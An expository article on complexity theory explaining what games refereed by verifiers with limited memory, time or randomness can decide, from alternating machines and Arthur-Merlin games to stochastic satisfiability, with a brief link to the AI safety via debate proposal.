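# Games refereed by verifiers with little memory or randomness

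## Players, referees and the resources a referee may lack

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, a refereed game is a way to settle a yes-or-no question. One or two powerful players argue over the answer, and a much weaker machine, the referee, follows the argument and decides. With the players' help, the referee can settle much harder questions than it could alone. How much harder depends on how much memory, time and randomness it has, and on whether it can reread what the players wrote.

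Three dots, A, B and C, are joined by one-way arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. A marker starts on A. Two players take turns pushing it along an arrow, and a player who cannot move loses. The referee has to decide whether the player who moves first can force a win. On this triangle the first player cannot, because the marker goes round forever and an endless game does not count as a win. If each arrow can be used only once, the first player does win. The first player moves to B, the second to C and the first back to A, and then the second player is stuck because the only arrow out of A has already been used.

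The extra rule also requires the referee to remember more. Without it, the referee needs to remember only where the marker is and whose turn it is, which takes 21 bits on a graph (any collection of dots and arrows) with a million dots. With the rule, the referee must also remember which arrows the players have used, which takes another ten million bits if the graph has ten million arrows. Without that record, the referee cannot check a player's complaint that the other has reused an arrow. If the players write down their moves and the referee can reread them, the referee no longer needs the record, because two bookmarks are enough to compare every pair of moves. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls the version with the rule "generalized geography", and it is a standard example of a hard game.

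### The model

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given starting dot in a given graph. The length of the input is n. The prover is the player who argues that the answer is yes, and the refuter argues that it is no. Both have unlimited computing power and try only to win, regardless of the truth. The verifier, or referee, is the weak machine that decides who wins. The transcript is the sequence of messages that the players send.

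In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz have the two players take turns writing single symbols on a tape, which the verifier reads without sending any messages. The refuter always sees everything, but the prover's view varies. In a complete-information debate the prover sees everything the refuter writes. In a partial-information debate the refuter may hide some symbols, and in a zero-information debate it hides them all. They compare a prover with this limited view to a deaf debater who learns only what the opponent chooses to put on the board.

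An interactive proof has a prover but no refuter, so the verifier itself challenges the prover by sending messages back. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* surveys what such verifiers can do with little memory, and most of the definitions below follow hers.

A configuration of a machine consists of its internal state, the places it is reading, and the contents of its working memory at one moment. In the marker game without the extra rule, a configuration is a dot and a player to move, so a graph with a million dots has two million configurations. More generally, a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

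A verifier that flips no coins decides a problem if, on every yes input, the prover has a strategy that makes the verifier accept no matter what the refuter does, and, on every no input, the refuter can defeat any strategy of the prover.

### P, NP, PSPACE and EXP

P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a machine can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. In game terms, NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time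 verifier can settle when a prover speaks once and nobody replies.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins a game of polynomial length in which both players see everything is in PSPACE. In Feigenbaum's main illustration, the players take turns setting the true-or-false variables of a logical formula in a fixed order, and the prover wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding who wins that game is PSPACE-complete, which means that a quick translation turns any problem in PSPACE into it, so a fast method for this game would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Generalized geography is PSPACE-complete too. EXP allows exponential time, a number of steps such as 2 to the power n or 2 to the power n².

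Theorists have proved that each of these classes lies inside the next:

log space ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

They know much less about which of the inclusions are strict. PSPACE contains problems that no log-space machine can solve, and EXP contains problems outside P by the time hierarchy theorem, under which a machine with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns founded that line of work in 1965. Computational Complexity's obituary *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) credits a paper by Stearns and F. C. Hennie with the tightest known version of the theorem. So at least one of the three steps from P to EXP is strict, but nobody knows which. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The proof that November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, did not provide a method for separating the ordinary classes, as Fortnow explained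 in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

An extra resource that lifts a referee from P to EXP provably makes it more powerful. Nearly all theorists believe the same of a resource that lifts a referee from P or NP to PSPACE, but no one has proved it.

### What a referee may lack

Theorists restrict verifiers in five main ways, alone or in combination:

- Memory may be logarithmic, enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers into the input, or constant, in which case it does not grow with the input at all.
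- Time is usually polynomial.
- Random bits may be few; with logarithmically many coin flips, there are only polynomially many ways for all the flips to come out.
- The verifier may read only a few symbols of the transcript, sometimes a number that stays fixed however long the argument runs.
- One-way reading means that the verifier sees each symbol of the transcript once, in order, though it can usually still go back over the input.

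Authors differ on when a limit has to hold. Condon requires a verifier to keep within its limits against every prover, honest or not. She measures time by the expected number of steps, because unlucky coin flips can lengthen the run of a machine with constant memory. Demirci and colleagues measure resource use only in debates where the truthful player does its best. The limits also affect one another. A log-space machine that flips no coins and always halts must finish in polynomial time, because if it ever returned to an earlier configuration, it would repeat itself forever. That argument does not apply so simply when players feed the machine new symbols.

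### Coins, error and halting

A verifier's coins are public if the players see each flip as it happens, and private if only the verifier sees them. Suppose a prover is about to make two claims, and the verifier, which has room to store only one, flips a coin beforehand to choose which to check. If the coin is private, a prover who lies in one claim has an even chance of being caught, but if it is public, the prover can put the lie in the claim that won't be stored. A verifier with more room could store both claims and flip the coin afterwards, so secrecy matters most to a verifier with little memory. When the coins are public, the prover can follow the verifier's whole computation, and Condon notes that it then loses nothing by choosing each reply from the input and the verifier's current configuration alone.

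A verifier that tosses coins will sometimes be wrong, so the definition of deciding a problem must limit how often. Under bounded error, the probability of a correct verdict must exceed one half by a fixed margin. Condon requires a probability above 3/4, and other authors use 2/3. Under unbounded error, the probability need only exceed one half, and the margin may shrink as the input grows.

The difference matters because it determines how many repetitions a reliable verdict needs. If each run is right with probability 2/3, the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. If that probability exceeds 1/2 by only 2 to the power −n, a reliable majority takes on the order of 4 to the power n runs, which for n = 100 is about 10 to the power 60. Most of the theorems in Condon's survey still hold if the error must be exponentially small. The exceptions are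 those that limit the number of random bits, since every repetition needs new ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a log-space machine working alone with coins, bounded error and polynomial time solves exactly the problems that a log-space machine solves without coins (L = RL = BPL). Fortnow reported the result in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). He added in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) that a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed by the middle of the month. So where coins do make a log-space referee stronger, it is because the referee uses them against players.

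A game may also go on forever. In the triangle game without the extra rule, a referee with logarithmic memory can count moves and stop the game once the count exceeds the number of configurations, because a prover who can win can do so without repeating a configuration. A referee with constant memory cannot count that far. Demirci and colleagues therefore allow infinitely long debates, in which a losing player may try to keep the verifier running forever so that it never reaches the correct decision.

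Theorists deal with this using two definitions, both of which require the verifier to accept yes inputs with high probability. On a no input, the strong definition requires it to reject with high probability, and so to stop. The weak definition requires only that it seldom accept, so it may run for ever. The choice makes no difference for most classes of verifier, but it matters enormously for constant memory. Condon and Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that, under the weak definition, a constant-memory verifier with private coins and one prover can handle every recursively enumerable problem, that is, every problem whose yes answers some program would eventually confirm. One of these is whether a given computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide. The verifier does not decide it either, because it may run for ever when given a false claim, which the weak definition allows.

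### Where the model came from

The two-player game entered complexity theory as a kind of machine, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described in *Alternation* (1981). The machine has two sorts of choice. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its possible next steps does, and a universal configuration leads to acceptance only if all of them do. It is as if a player who wants acceptance chose the next step at existential configurations and a player who wants rejection chose it at universal ones. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer too had to deal with endless play, so they added a third label, beside accept and reject, for configurations that no finite computation settles. All six configurations of the triangle game, three dots with either player to move, would get this label.

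Their main theorem is that alternation moves each class up exactly one step. Alternating logarithmic space is P, alternating polynomial time is PSPACE, and alternating polynomial space is EXP.

Papadimitriou (1983) then replaced the refuter with a "disinterested opponent" who moves at random, and called the result a game against nature. The prover wins if it can make the probability of acceptance at least one half. With a polynomial-time referee, these games again give PSPACE, the same class as games against a refuter.

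László Babai and, independently, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. According to Condon, an early motive was to broaden the idea of proof that underlies NP. A verifier that flips coins and asks questions can gather statistical evidence that a claim is true, whereas an NP verifier needs a complete written proof. Babai's version, which he named Arthur-Merlin games, used public coins, while the other group's verifier could keep its coins private.

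Between 1986 and 1988, Condon and Richard Ladner developed the probabilistic game automaton, a general model of two-person games with chance moves. Games against nature, Arthur-Merlin games and interactive proofs are all special cases of this model. Condon and Ladner also studied games against "unknown nature", in which the random player's moves are partly hidden from the other player.

The subject found a new audience when Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. They observed that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE. A person judging a long debate has limited memory and attention as well as limited time, and complexity theorists had been studying what such a referee can decide for more than thirty years.

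## Referees without coins: logarithmic memory decides exactly P

A referee that flips no coins is the easiest to analyse, because its verdict depends only on the input and on what the players write. Such referees can decide exactly the problems in P when they have logarithmic memory and read the debate once. The proof uses the alternating machines of Chandra and colleagues.

### Debates as alternating machines

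An alternating machine has two players, one who wants it to accept and one who wants it to reject. The first player chooses the next step at existential configurations, and the second chooses it at universal ones. A configuration is winning if the first player can force acceptance from it, and losing if the second can force rejection. The machine accepts an input if its starting configuration is winning.

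Demirci and colleagues prove that alternating machines and coinless referees of complete-information debates have the same power within the same memory and time. To turn an alternating machine into a debate, the referee keeps the machine's current configuration in memory. The prover writes a symbol to choose the next step at an existential configuration, and the refuter does so at a universal one. The referee carries out the chosen step, but a player who chooses a step that the machine's rules forbid loses at once.

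An alternating machine can simulate a debate by running the referee's program. When the referee would read the next symbol, the machine branches over every symbol that could be written there, existentially if the symbol is the prover's and universally if it is the refuter's. The machine stores only what the referee stores, so the referee's memory and time bounds carry over.

Chandra and colleagues also describe the alternating machine as a tree of parallel processes. Each process starts a copy of itself for every possible next step, waits for the copies' results, and returns its own result to its parent. The tree can be enormous, but the referee of a debate is an ordinary machine that follows only one branch. That branch gives the right verdict only because both players choose well. A poor player can lose from a winning configuration, and the referee would not detect the mistake.

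### Why the referee can decide no more than P

Katz (2005), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, counts the configurations of a machine with logarithmic memory by multiplying four numbers: the states, the positions on the input, the possible contents of the working memory, and the positions within that memory. For a referee with ten states, 20 bits of memory, and an input of 1,024 symbols, the product is 10 × 1,024 × 2²⁰ × 20, or about 200 billion. If the memory is 2 log₂ n bits for an input of n symbols, doubling the input multiplies the count by about nine. The count grows polynomially, so a polynomial-time algorithm can list every configuration.

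The algorithm of Chandra and colleagues starts with every configuration undecided. It labels the accepting and rejecting ones, then sweeps through the list repeatedly, labelling each configuration as soon as the labels of its next steps settle it. For example, one winning next step is enough to settle an existential configuration. The algorithm stops when a sweep changes nothing. Labels never change, and every sweep but the last assigns at least one, so the number of sweeps is at most one more than the number of configurations.

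The marker game illustrates the sweeps. Suppose players may reuse arrows, and the triangle with arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A gains a fourth dot, D, with an arrow from C to D. There are now eight configurations, since either player may be to move at each dot. No arrow leaves D, so the first sweep labels D as lost for the player to move. The second sweep labels C as won, because a player there can move to D. The only arrow from B leads to C, where the opponent wins, so the third sweep labels B as lost, and the fourth labels A as won. The first player, starting at A, can therefore force a win, which was impossible without D.

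Configurations from which neither player can force a finish stay undecided, and for the verdict they count as not won by the prover.

### Why it can decide everything in P

In the other direction, the players must convince a referee with logarithmic memory of the outcome of a polynomial-time computation too large for the referee to store. Chandra and colleagues arrange the computation as a table. Row t shows the machine's tape after t steps, and each column is a position on the tape. A symbol for the machine's current state stands just to the left of the cell the machine is reading. Each step changes the tape only near that symbol, so the entry in row t and column j depends on only four entries in the row above, those in columns j − 1 to j + 2.

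The prover opens by claiming that the accepting state appears in the table at a certain row and column. The debate then repeats one round:

1. The prover gives the four entries above the one in dispute.
2. The referee checks that those four would produce the disputed entry under the machine's rules. If they would not, the prover loses.
3. The refuter picks one of the four, and that becomes the entry in dispute.

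Each round moves up one row. Row 0 is the initial tape, which holds the input, so the referee can look up the answer there itself.

Suppose the prover's opening claim is false. Four true entries always produce a true entry below them, so if the prover's four entries produce a false one, at least one of the four is false. The refuter picks a false one, and the prover must then defend it using entries from the row above. This repeats until row 0, where the input contradicts the prover's claim. If the opening claim is true, the prover can give true entries every time and win whatever the refuter picks.

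For a computation of a million steps, the table can have a million rows and a million columns, or a trillion entries. The referee stores a 20-bit row number, a 20-bit column number, and a few symbols. The debate can last a million rounds, though, so the players' help saves the referee memory but not time.

### A circuit with six gates

Debates can be much shorter when the computation takes the form of a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into one output bit. The lecture notes *Alternating Turing machines*, from a 2021/2022 course at National Taiwan University, take this route to the same theorem. Here is a circuit with four input bits, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0:

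| Gate | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 |
| 2 | b OR c | 1 |
| 3 | NOT gate 1 | 1 |
| 4 | c AND d | 0 |
| 5 | gate 2 AND gate 3 | 1 |
| 6 (output) | gate 4 OR gate 5 | 1 |

The prover argues that the output is 1 and the refuter that it is 0. They start at gate 6 and work back towards the input bits. At an OR gate, the player arguing for 1 chooses which incoming wire to follow, because a single 1 makes the gate 1. At an AND gate, the player arguing for 0 chooses, because a single 0 makes the gate 0. At a NOT gate, the players swap sides. When they reach an input bit, the referee looks it up, and the player arguing for its actual value wins.

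At gate 6 the prover moves to gate 5, which is an AND gate, so the refuter chooses next. If the refuter moves to gate 2, the prover moves to c, which is 1, and wins. If the refuter moves to gate 3, the players swap roles, and the refuter has to argue that gate 1 is 1. Gate 1 is an AND gate, so the player arguing for 0 chooses. That is now the prover, who moves to b, which is 0, and wins. If the prover had moved from gate 6 to gate 4 instead, the refuter could have won by moving to d.

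The referee remembers only the current gate or input and which player is arguing for 1. For a circuit with a million gates and inputs in all, that takes 21 bits, plus a few pointers for reading the circuit's description. A machine that evaluated the gates in order and recorded every value could need close to a million bits. Tracking the players' sides with a single bit comes from Chandra and colleagues. Their original machines also had negating states, which they showed how to remove by remembering only whether the number of negations so far is odd or even.

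This debate lasts no longer than the depth of the circuit, which is the greatest number of gates between an input bit and the output. A circuit with a million gates may be only 20 deep. Condon uses NC for the class of problems that an alternating machine can decide with logarithmic memory in time bounded by a fixed power of log n. Many parallel processors can also solve these problems very fast. Theorists expect NC to be smaller than P, so a referee with this limit on time as well as memory probably could not decide every problem in P.

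### Other amounts of memory and time

Debates and alternating machines match so closely that Demirci and colleagues can derive the power of every coinless referee of a complete-information debate from earlier results on alternation by Chandra and others. In the table, L is the class of problems that a log-space machine can solve without help.

| Limit on the referee | Problems it decides alone | Problems it decides with a debate, read once |
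|---|---|---|
| Constant memory | regular languages | regular languages |
| Logarithmic memory | L | P |
| Polynomial memory | PSPACE | EXP |
| Polynomial time | P | PSPACE |

These classes assume that the prover sees everything; a refuter who can hide messages changes those for limited memory.

The same two arguments give the entry for polynomial memory, with exponentially many configurations to label and pointers long enough to address an exponentially large table.

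The polynomial-time referee needs a different argument. A machine with polynomial memory can run for an exponential number of steps, say 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for a debate of reasonable length to check one by one. So the prover claims that the machine gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and writes down the configuration at the halfway point. The refuter chooses which half to dispute, the prover writes down the configuration in the middle of that half, and after 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the referee can check. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) summarizes the relation as "Space is just alternating time." A log-space referee could not run this debate because it cannot store even one of the configurations.

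Constant memory is the one case in the table where theorists have settled whether the players help. They do not, because the referee still recognises only regular languages. These are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass over the input, such as the strings with an even number of a's. Chandra and colleagues studied players who argue before a referee with k states that reads the input from left to right. For any given remainder of the input, some of the k states are winning and the others are not, which makes 2^k possible patterns. A machine without players can reach the same verdict by tracking how the verdict depends on that pattern. This takes at most 2^(2^k) states, or about 4.3 billion for k = 5, and they showed that in general it cannot be done with fewer. The players can therefore make a very small referee do the work of a very large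 one, but the larger machine still has a fixed number of states.

With the players' help, a constant-memory referee with one reading head on the input can decide only the regular languages, because it cannot keep track of its place. If it has several heads, with the number fixed for each problem, the players enable it to decide exactly the problems in P.

In the other three cases, nobody has proved that the players help, because nobody has ruled out L = P, P = PSPACE or PSPACE = EXP.

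### When the referee can reread the debate

In the debates above, the log-space referee could hold the whole state of the argument in its memory, so reading only once did not limit it. The restriction matters when a player's later move has to agree with an earlier one, as in the marker game, where no one may reuse an arrow.

The PSPACE-complete game in which the players set the variables of a formula in turn shows the difference most clearly. It corresponds to what Bun (2023), in *PSPACE-Completeness of TQBF, Logspace Computation*, calls a quantified Boolean formula, where "there is" or "for all" governs each variable. Hirsch (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, states that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas in clause form. Such a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause needs at least one of its variables, or negated variables, to be true. An example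 with three variables is:

there is an x such that for all y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The prover chooses x and z, and the refuter chooses y. The last two clauses together force z to be the opposite of y, and the first clause holds for both values of y only if x is true. So the prover writes x = 1. If the refuter writes y = 1, the prover writes z = 0, and the transcript is 1, 1, 0.

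The referee now checks the clauses one at a time. For (x or y) it reads the first symbol and finds a 1. For (y or z) it reads the second symbol and finds a 1. For (not y or not z) it reads the second symbol again, which does not satisfy the clause, and then the third, which is 0 and does. The prover wins. Had the refuter written y = 0, the prover would have replied z = 1 and also won. The order of the moves is essential, because if the prover had to choose z before seeing y, the refuter could set y equal to z and make one of the last two clauses false.

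For a formula with a million variables and ten million clauses, the referee needs 24 bits for the clause number, 20 for its position in the transcript and a few more for its position within the clause. If it could read the transcript only once, the obvious method would store all million values.

The same method works for every problem in PSPACE, because a log-space machine can translate any of them into a formula of this kind. The referee has no room to store the formula, but it can recompute each symbol when needed, which only takes more time, as Katz explains for log-space translations in general. If the transcript has polynomial length, rereading it cannot take the referee beyond PSPACE. Once the transcript is complete, the players send the referee nothing new, so if it halts, it does so in polynomial time and is no more powerful than a polynomial-time referee.

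The same gap appears when there is no refuter and the prover hands over a written proof, or certificate. Williams (2001), in *Access Complexity*, proves that a log-space checker that reads the certificate once decides exactly NL, the class of problems that a log-space machine can solve if it may guess as it goes along. One example is whether a route leads from one dot to another in a graph. The certificate lists the dots along the route, and the checker needs to remember only the latest one. If the checker can reread the certificate, it decides exactly NP, because it can test a proposed solution of a logical formula clause by clause.

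| What a log-space referee reads (polynomial length) | Reads it once | Can reread it |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate from the prover alone | NL | NP |
| A debate between prover and refuter | P | PSPACE |

Since P lies inside NP, a log-space referee that can reread one side's written case can decide every problem it could decide by hearing both sides once. Whether it can decide more problems is the P versus NP question. Among the four classes in the table, NL and PSPACE are the only pair proved to be different.

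Williams also shows that a log-space checker that can reread its certificate can verify any problem in PSPACE without a refuter, if the certificate may be exponentially long. In the example above, the prover's full strategy has two branches, one for each value of y. If the refuter had 100 variables to set, the strategy could have 2¹⁰⁰ branches, about 10³⁰. A prover writing a complete proof in this form would have to cover them all, whereas in a debate the refuter picks one.

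Other techniques can replace rereading. In *Providing an Alternate Version of the Logspace Hierarchy*, Knittel, Novotná and colleagues studied exchanges with a fixed number of turns, each written on its own tape. A log-space machine that can move back and forth over k such tapes is as powerful as a polynomial-time machine with the same k turns. If the log-space machine can read each tape only once, it needs k + 1 turns to match that power. (They also state this for k = 0, which would make P equal to NL, but their argument works only for k ≥ 1.) In their construction, a player writes out many copies of a message, and the opponent, writing afterwards, gives a position where two copies differ. The machine reads that position before the copies, so it can compare the right symbols. This works only because all the tapes are complete before the machine begins to read, whereas in a live debate the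 copies would have gone by before the opponent could object.

A second reading head on the certificate is enough to let the checker verify any problem in NP, even if neither head can move backwards. In Williams's construction, the certificate repeats the proposed solution once for every clause. One head checks the clauses while the other reads one full copy ahead, so the checker can compare each copy with the next.

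Williams gives a log-space machine a blank tape of polynomial length, where it can write each cell only once but read it as often as it likes. Without any players, that machine decides exactly P, the same class as a log-space referee who hears a debate once. A referee with both the debate and the tape can copy down the transcript and reread it, which takes it to PSPACE. The judge in the proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei has polynomial time, enough to keep a copy of everything the debaters write, whereas a judge with logarithmic memory who hears the debate once and takes no notes can decide only the problems in P.

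## Referees with public coins: games against nature and Markov decision processes

In the circuit debate, the prover faces a refuter who looks for the weakest point of every claim. In Papadimitriou's games against nature, fair coin flips determine the refuter's moves, and the prover needs a strategy that wins with probability at least one half. Many practical problems have this form because events such as equipment failures and tile shuffles happen by chance.

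A referee that uses public coin flips in place of a refuter can decide the same problems as one that has a refuter, whether the referee is limited to polynomial time or to logarithmic memory. This holds even though, in any single game, random moves usually miss the one move that would expose a false claim.

### Stochastic satisfiability

The standard example is stochastic satisfiability, which Feigenbaum describes as a game on a logical formula in clause form. The prover sets the odd-numbered variables and a coin sets the even-numbered ones, in order. Here is a formula with four variables:

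(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₂ or not x₃)

The prover can work out its chances from the last move back to the first:

| x₁ (prover) | x₂ (coin) | Best x₃ (prover) | Chance that the formula comes out true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | either | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | either | 0 |

Choosing x₁ = 1 gives an average of 3/4, and choosing x₁ = 0 gives 1/2, so the best probability is 3/4 and the answer is yes. Against a refuter, the prover would lose this game, because the refuter could set both x₂ and x₄ to 0.

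A machine with polynomial memory can do the same calculation for any formula. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the table, but the machine goes through them one at a time and keeps only one partial result for each variable, or about 100 fractions of roughly 50 binary digits each. So stochastic satisfiability is in PSPACE.

It is also PSPACE-complete. The proof starts from the game in which a prover and a refuter set the variables, and replaces the refuter's moves with coin flips. If the prover could beat every refuter, it still wins with certainty. If it could not, every strategy loses to at least one sequence of coin flips, so with 20 refuter variables the prover wins with probability at most 1 − 2⁻²⁰. Adding a clause that consists of a single new variable set by a coin moves the threshold from 1 to 1/2. The clause fails half the time, which halves every winning probability,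 so the prover's best is now exactly 1/2 if it could beat the refuter and at most 0.4999995 if it could not.

Nobody could detect such a small difference by playing the game a few times, so Babai's Arthur-Merlin games require bounded error. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, followed by Shamir, proved around 1990 that games of polynomial length still decide all of PSPACE under this requirement. They used the sum-check protocol, in which a prover defends a claimed sum against random challenges.

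Their theorem implies that finding even a very crude estimate of the best probability is as hard as solving the game exactly. Feigenbaum states that a polynomial-time translation turns any problem in PSPACE into a formula with n variables whose best probability is 1 on yes inputs and, for any ε below 1, less than 2 to the power −n^ε on no inputs. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.9, the second probability is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so such an estimate would separate the two cases.

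Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved similar results in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* for problems that seem unrelated to logic. One is finding a traveller's best chance of crossing a network whose links fail at random, at rates that depend on where the traveller is. Another is solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles while some tiles lie hidden under others in random order. Approximating the player's best chance of clearing the table is PSPACE-hard, even to within a certain fixed power of n.

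*The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control* (Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2026) studies another game in which a marker moves on a graph. When the marker first reaches a dot, a coin decides which of two players will control that dot for the rest of the game. Deciding whether one player can reach a target with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete. As in the marker game with single-use arrows, the state of play includes a record that grows with the graph.

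### Logarithmic memory: the game as a Markov decision process

A log-space referee has only polynomially many configurations, and a prover who sees every coin always knows the current one. The game is then a Markov decision process, a system that moves among a fixed set of states. At some states a decision maker picks the next state, and at others the next state is random.

Condon used this to prove that a log-space referee with public coins, one prover and bounded error decides exactly the problems in P. Theorists write this as AM(log-space) = P, where AM stands for Arthur-Merlin. One half of the proof has to show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find out who wins. For each configuration i, let p(i) be the best probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve from there. These numbers obey three rules:

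- p(i) is 1 if i accepts and 0 if i rejects.
- If a coin leads from i to j or k, then p(i) = ½(p(j) + p(k)).
- If the prover chooses between j and k, then p(i) = max(p(j), p(k)).

Consider a game with five configurations: A, B, C, accept and reject. At A the prover moves to B or C. At B a coin leads to accept or to C, and at C a coin leads to A or to reject. Writing a, b and c for the three unknown probabilities gives

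a = max(b, c), b = ½(1 + c), c = ½a.

A prover who always moves from A to C never reaches accept. One who always moves from A to B gets b = ½ + ¼b, so b = 2/3. The solution is a = b = 2/3 and c = 1/3, so the prover's chance of reaching accept from A is above one half.

The repeated sweeps that label the configurations of a game without coins do not work here. If all three unknowns start at 0 and the algorithm applies the equations repeatedly, a becomes 1/2, then 5/8, then 21/32, approaching 2/3 but never reaching it. In larger games, getting close to the limit can take exponentially many sweeps.

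Condon instead solves the equations with a linear program, which finds the smallest value of a sum subject to linear inequalities. She takes it from Derman's work on decision processes. For the example, the program is to minimise a + b + c subject to

a ≥ b, a ≥ c, b ≥ ½(1 + c), c ≥ ½a, with none of them negative.

The two inequalities a ≥ b and a ≥ c force a to be at least as large as both b and c, and minimising then lowers a until it equals the larger one. Minimising is needed because no linear inequality can express "the larger of b and c", and setting a, b and c all to 1 also satisfies every inequality. No smaller solution exists, because the inequalities give a ≥ b ≥ ½ + ½c ≥ ½ + ¼a, so a is at least 2/3, which makes c at least 1/3 and b at least 2/3.

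The program has one unknown and at most two inequalities for each configuration of the referee. Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time machine can compute p for the starting configuration and compare it with one half.

The equations have a single solution only if the game is sure to end. If a prover could move back and forth between two configurations forever, the equations might require only that the two configurations have equal values, and any number would satisfy them. Condon therefore has the verifier flip a polynomial number of extra coins after every step and reject if all of them come up heads. With 1,000 coins, this happens about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. If the polynomial is large enough, this rule rarely interrupts an honest proof, but it still ensures that every game ends with probability 1.

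### The converse, and why it takes exponential time

The other half of the theorem requires a public-coin verifier for every problem in P. Condon's verifier simulates an alternating log-space machine. The circuit debate illustrates the idea if a coin chooses the wire on the refuter's turns.

A prover with a true claim wins every run. If the claim is false, some sequence of refuter moves exposes it. In a circuit of depth 20, the refuter moves at most 20 times and chooses between two wires each time, so coin flips produce such a sequence with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The verifier must therefore repeat the game many times and reject the first time the prover loses.

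The verifier also needs a rule for stopping and accepting. After each run that the prover wins, it flips 23 coins and accepts if all of them come up heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 8.4 million. When the claim is false, the verifier is at least eight times as likely to catch the prover in a given run as to stop and accept, so it accepts with probability at most 1/8. When the claim is true, it always accepts eventually, after about 8.4 million runs on average.

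The verifier's memory stays small because it counts only the 23 coins, not the millions of runs, but its running time grows quickly with circuit depth. A circuit of depth 1,000 would take about 2¹⁰⁰³ runs, and the circuits for problems in P can have polynomial depth, so the expected time is exponential.

The delay comes from requiring bounded error. If the prover needs to win only with probability one half, the verifier can play a single run and use one more coin to halve the probabilities, as in stochastic satisfiability. Condon and Ladner had already compared such games with alternating machines in 1986. They called them games against known nature, because the prover sees the random moves, and used linear programming to show that they decide no more problems than alternating machines with the same memory. With logarithmic memory, both models decide exactly the problems in P.

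### Constant memory

A referee with constant memory can also wait for rare events. In 1981 Freivalds showed that, without any prover, it can recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The referee cannot count the letters, but it can check that both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 10. It then passes over the string repeatedly, flipping one coin per letter on each pass. The block of a's or the block of b's scores a point when all its coins come up heads and at least one of the other block's coins comes up tails.

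If the blocks differ in length, they differ by at least 10 letters, and the shorter one is more than 1,000 times as likely to score. The referee stops after eight points and accepts if both blocks have scored. It errs less than 1% of the time, whether or not the blocks are equal in length. But if each block has 30 letters, a point comes only about once in 500 million passes.

Condon describes how Dwork and Stockmeyer added a prover to referees of this kind. With public coins, a prover can point to the middle of a string, so the referee can recognise strings with a b in the centre, which it cannot do with coins alone. Even with a prover, a constant-memory referee with public coins cannot recognise every language in P, since it cannot recognise palindromes. If its expected time must be polynomial, it also cannot recognise the equal blocks or the strings with a b in the centre.

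### Adding a polynomial time limit

A log-space verifier that must finish in polynomial time cannot wait for an event of probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Fortnow showed in 1989 that such a verifier, with public coins, can still handle every problem in NL. He and Sipser extended this to LOGCFL, the class of problems that a log-space machine can translate into parsing a context-free grammar. In 1991 he and Lund extended it to NC, the problems solvable by very shallow circuits. They also showed that the verifier can handle all of P with slightly more memory, on the order of log² n / log log n. For an input of a million symbols, this is about 93, compared with 20 for log n.

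In the circuit debate, a false claim may rest on a single wrong wire, which random choices will probably miss. Fortnow and Lund avoid this problem by translating the logic into arithmetic modulo a prime number. AND becomes multiplication, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The resulting polynomials give the right answers for 0 and 1 but can also be evaluated at other numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 3 in one variable agree at no more than three points. If the prover sends a wrong one and the arithmetic is modulo 1,009, a random point exposes the difference with probability above 99.7%.

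The verifier uses such points to reduce a claim about an alternating machine to a claim about the same machine two steps later, and repeats this until the machine halts. Between rounds it has to store the current point, which has about one coordinate for each bit of a configuration. The prime must grow with the running time, so for a machine with 20-bit configurations that runs for a million steps, each coordinate needs about 25 bits and the point needs about 500.

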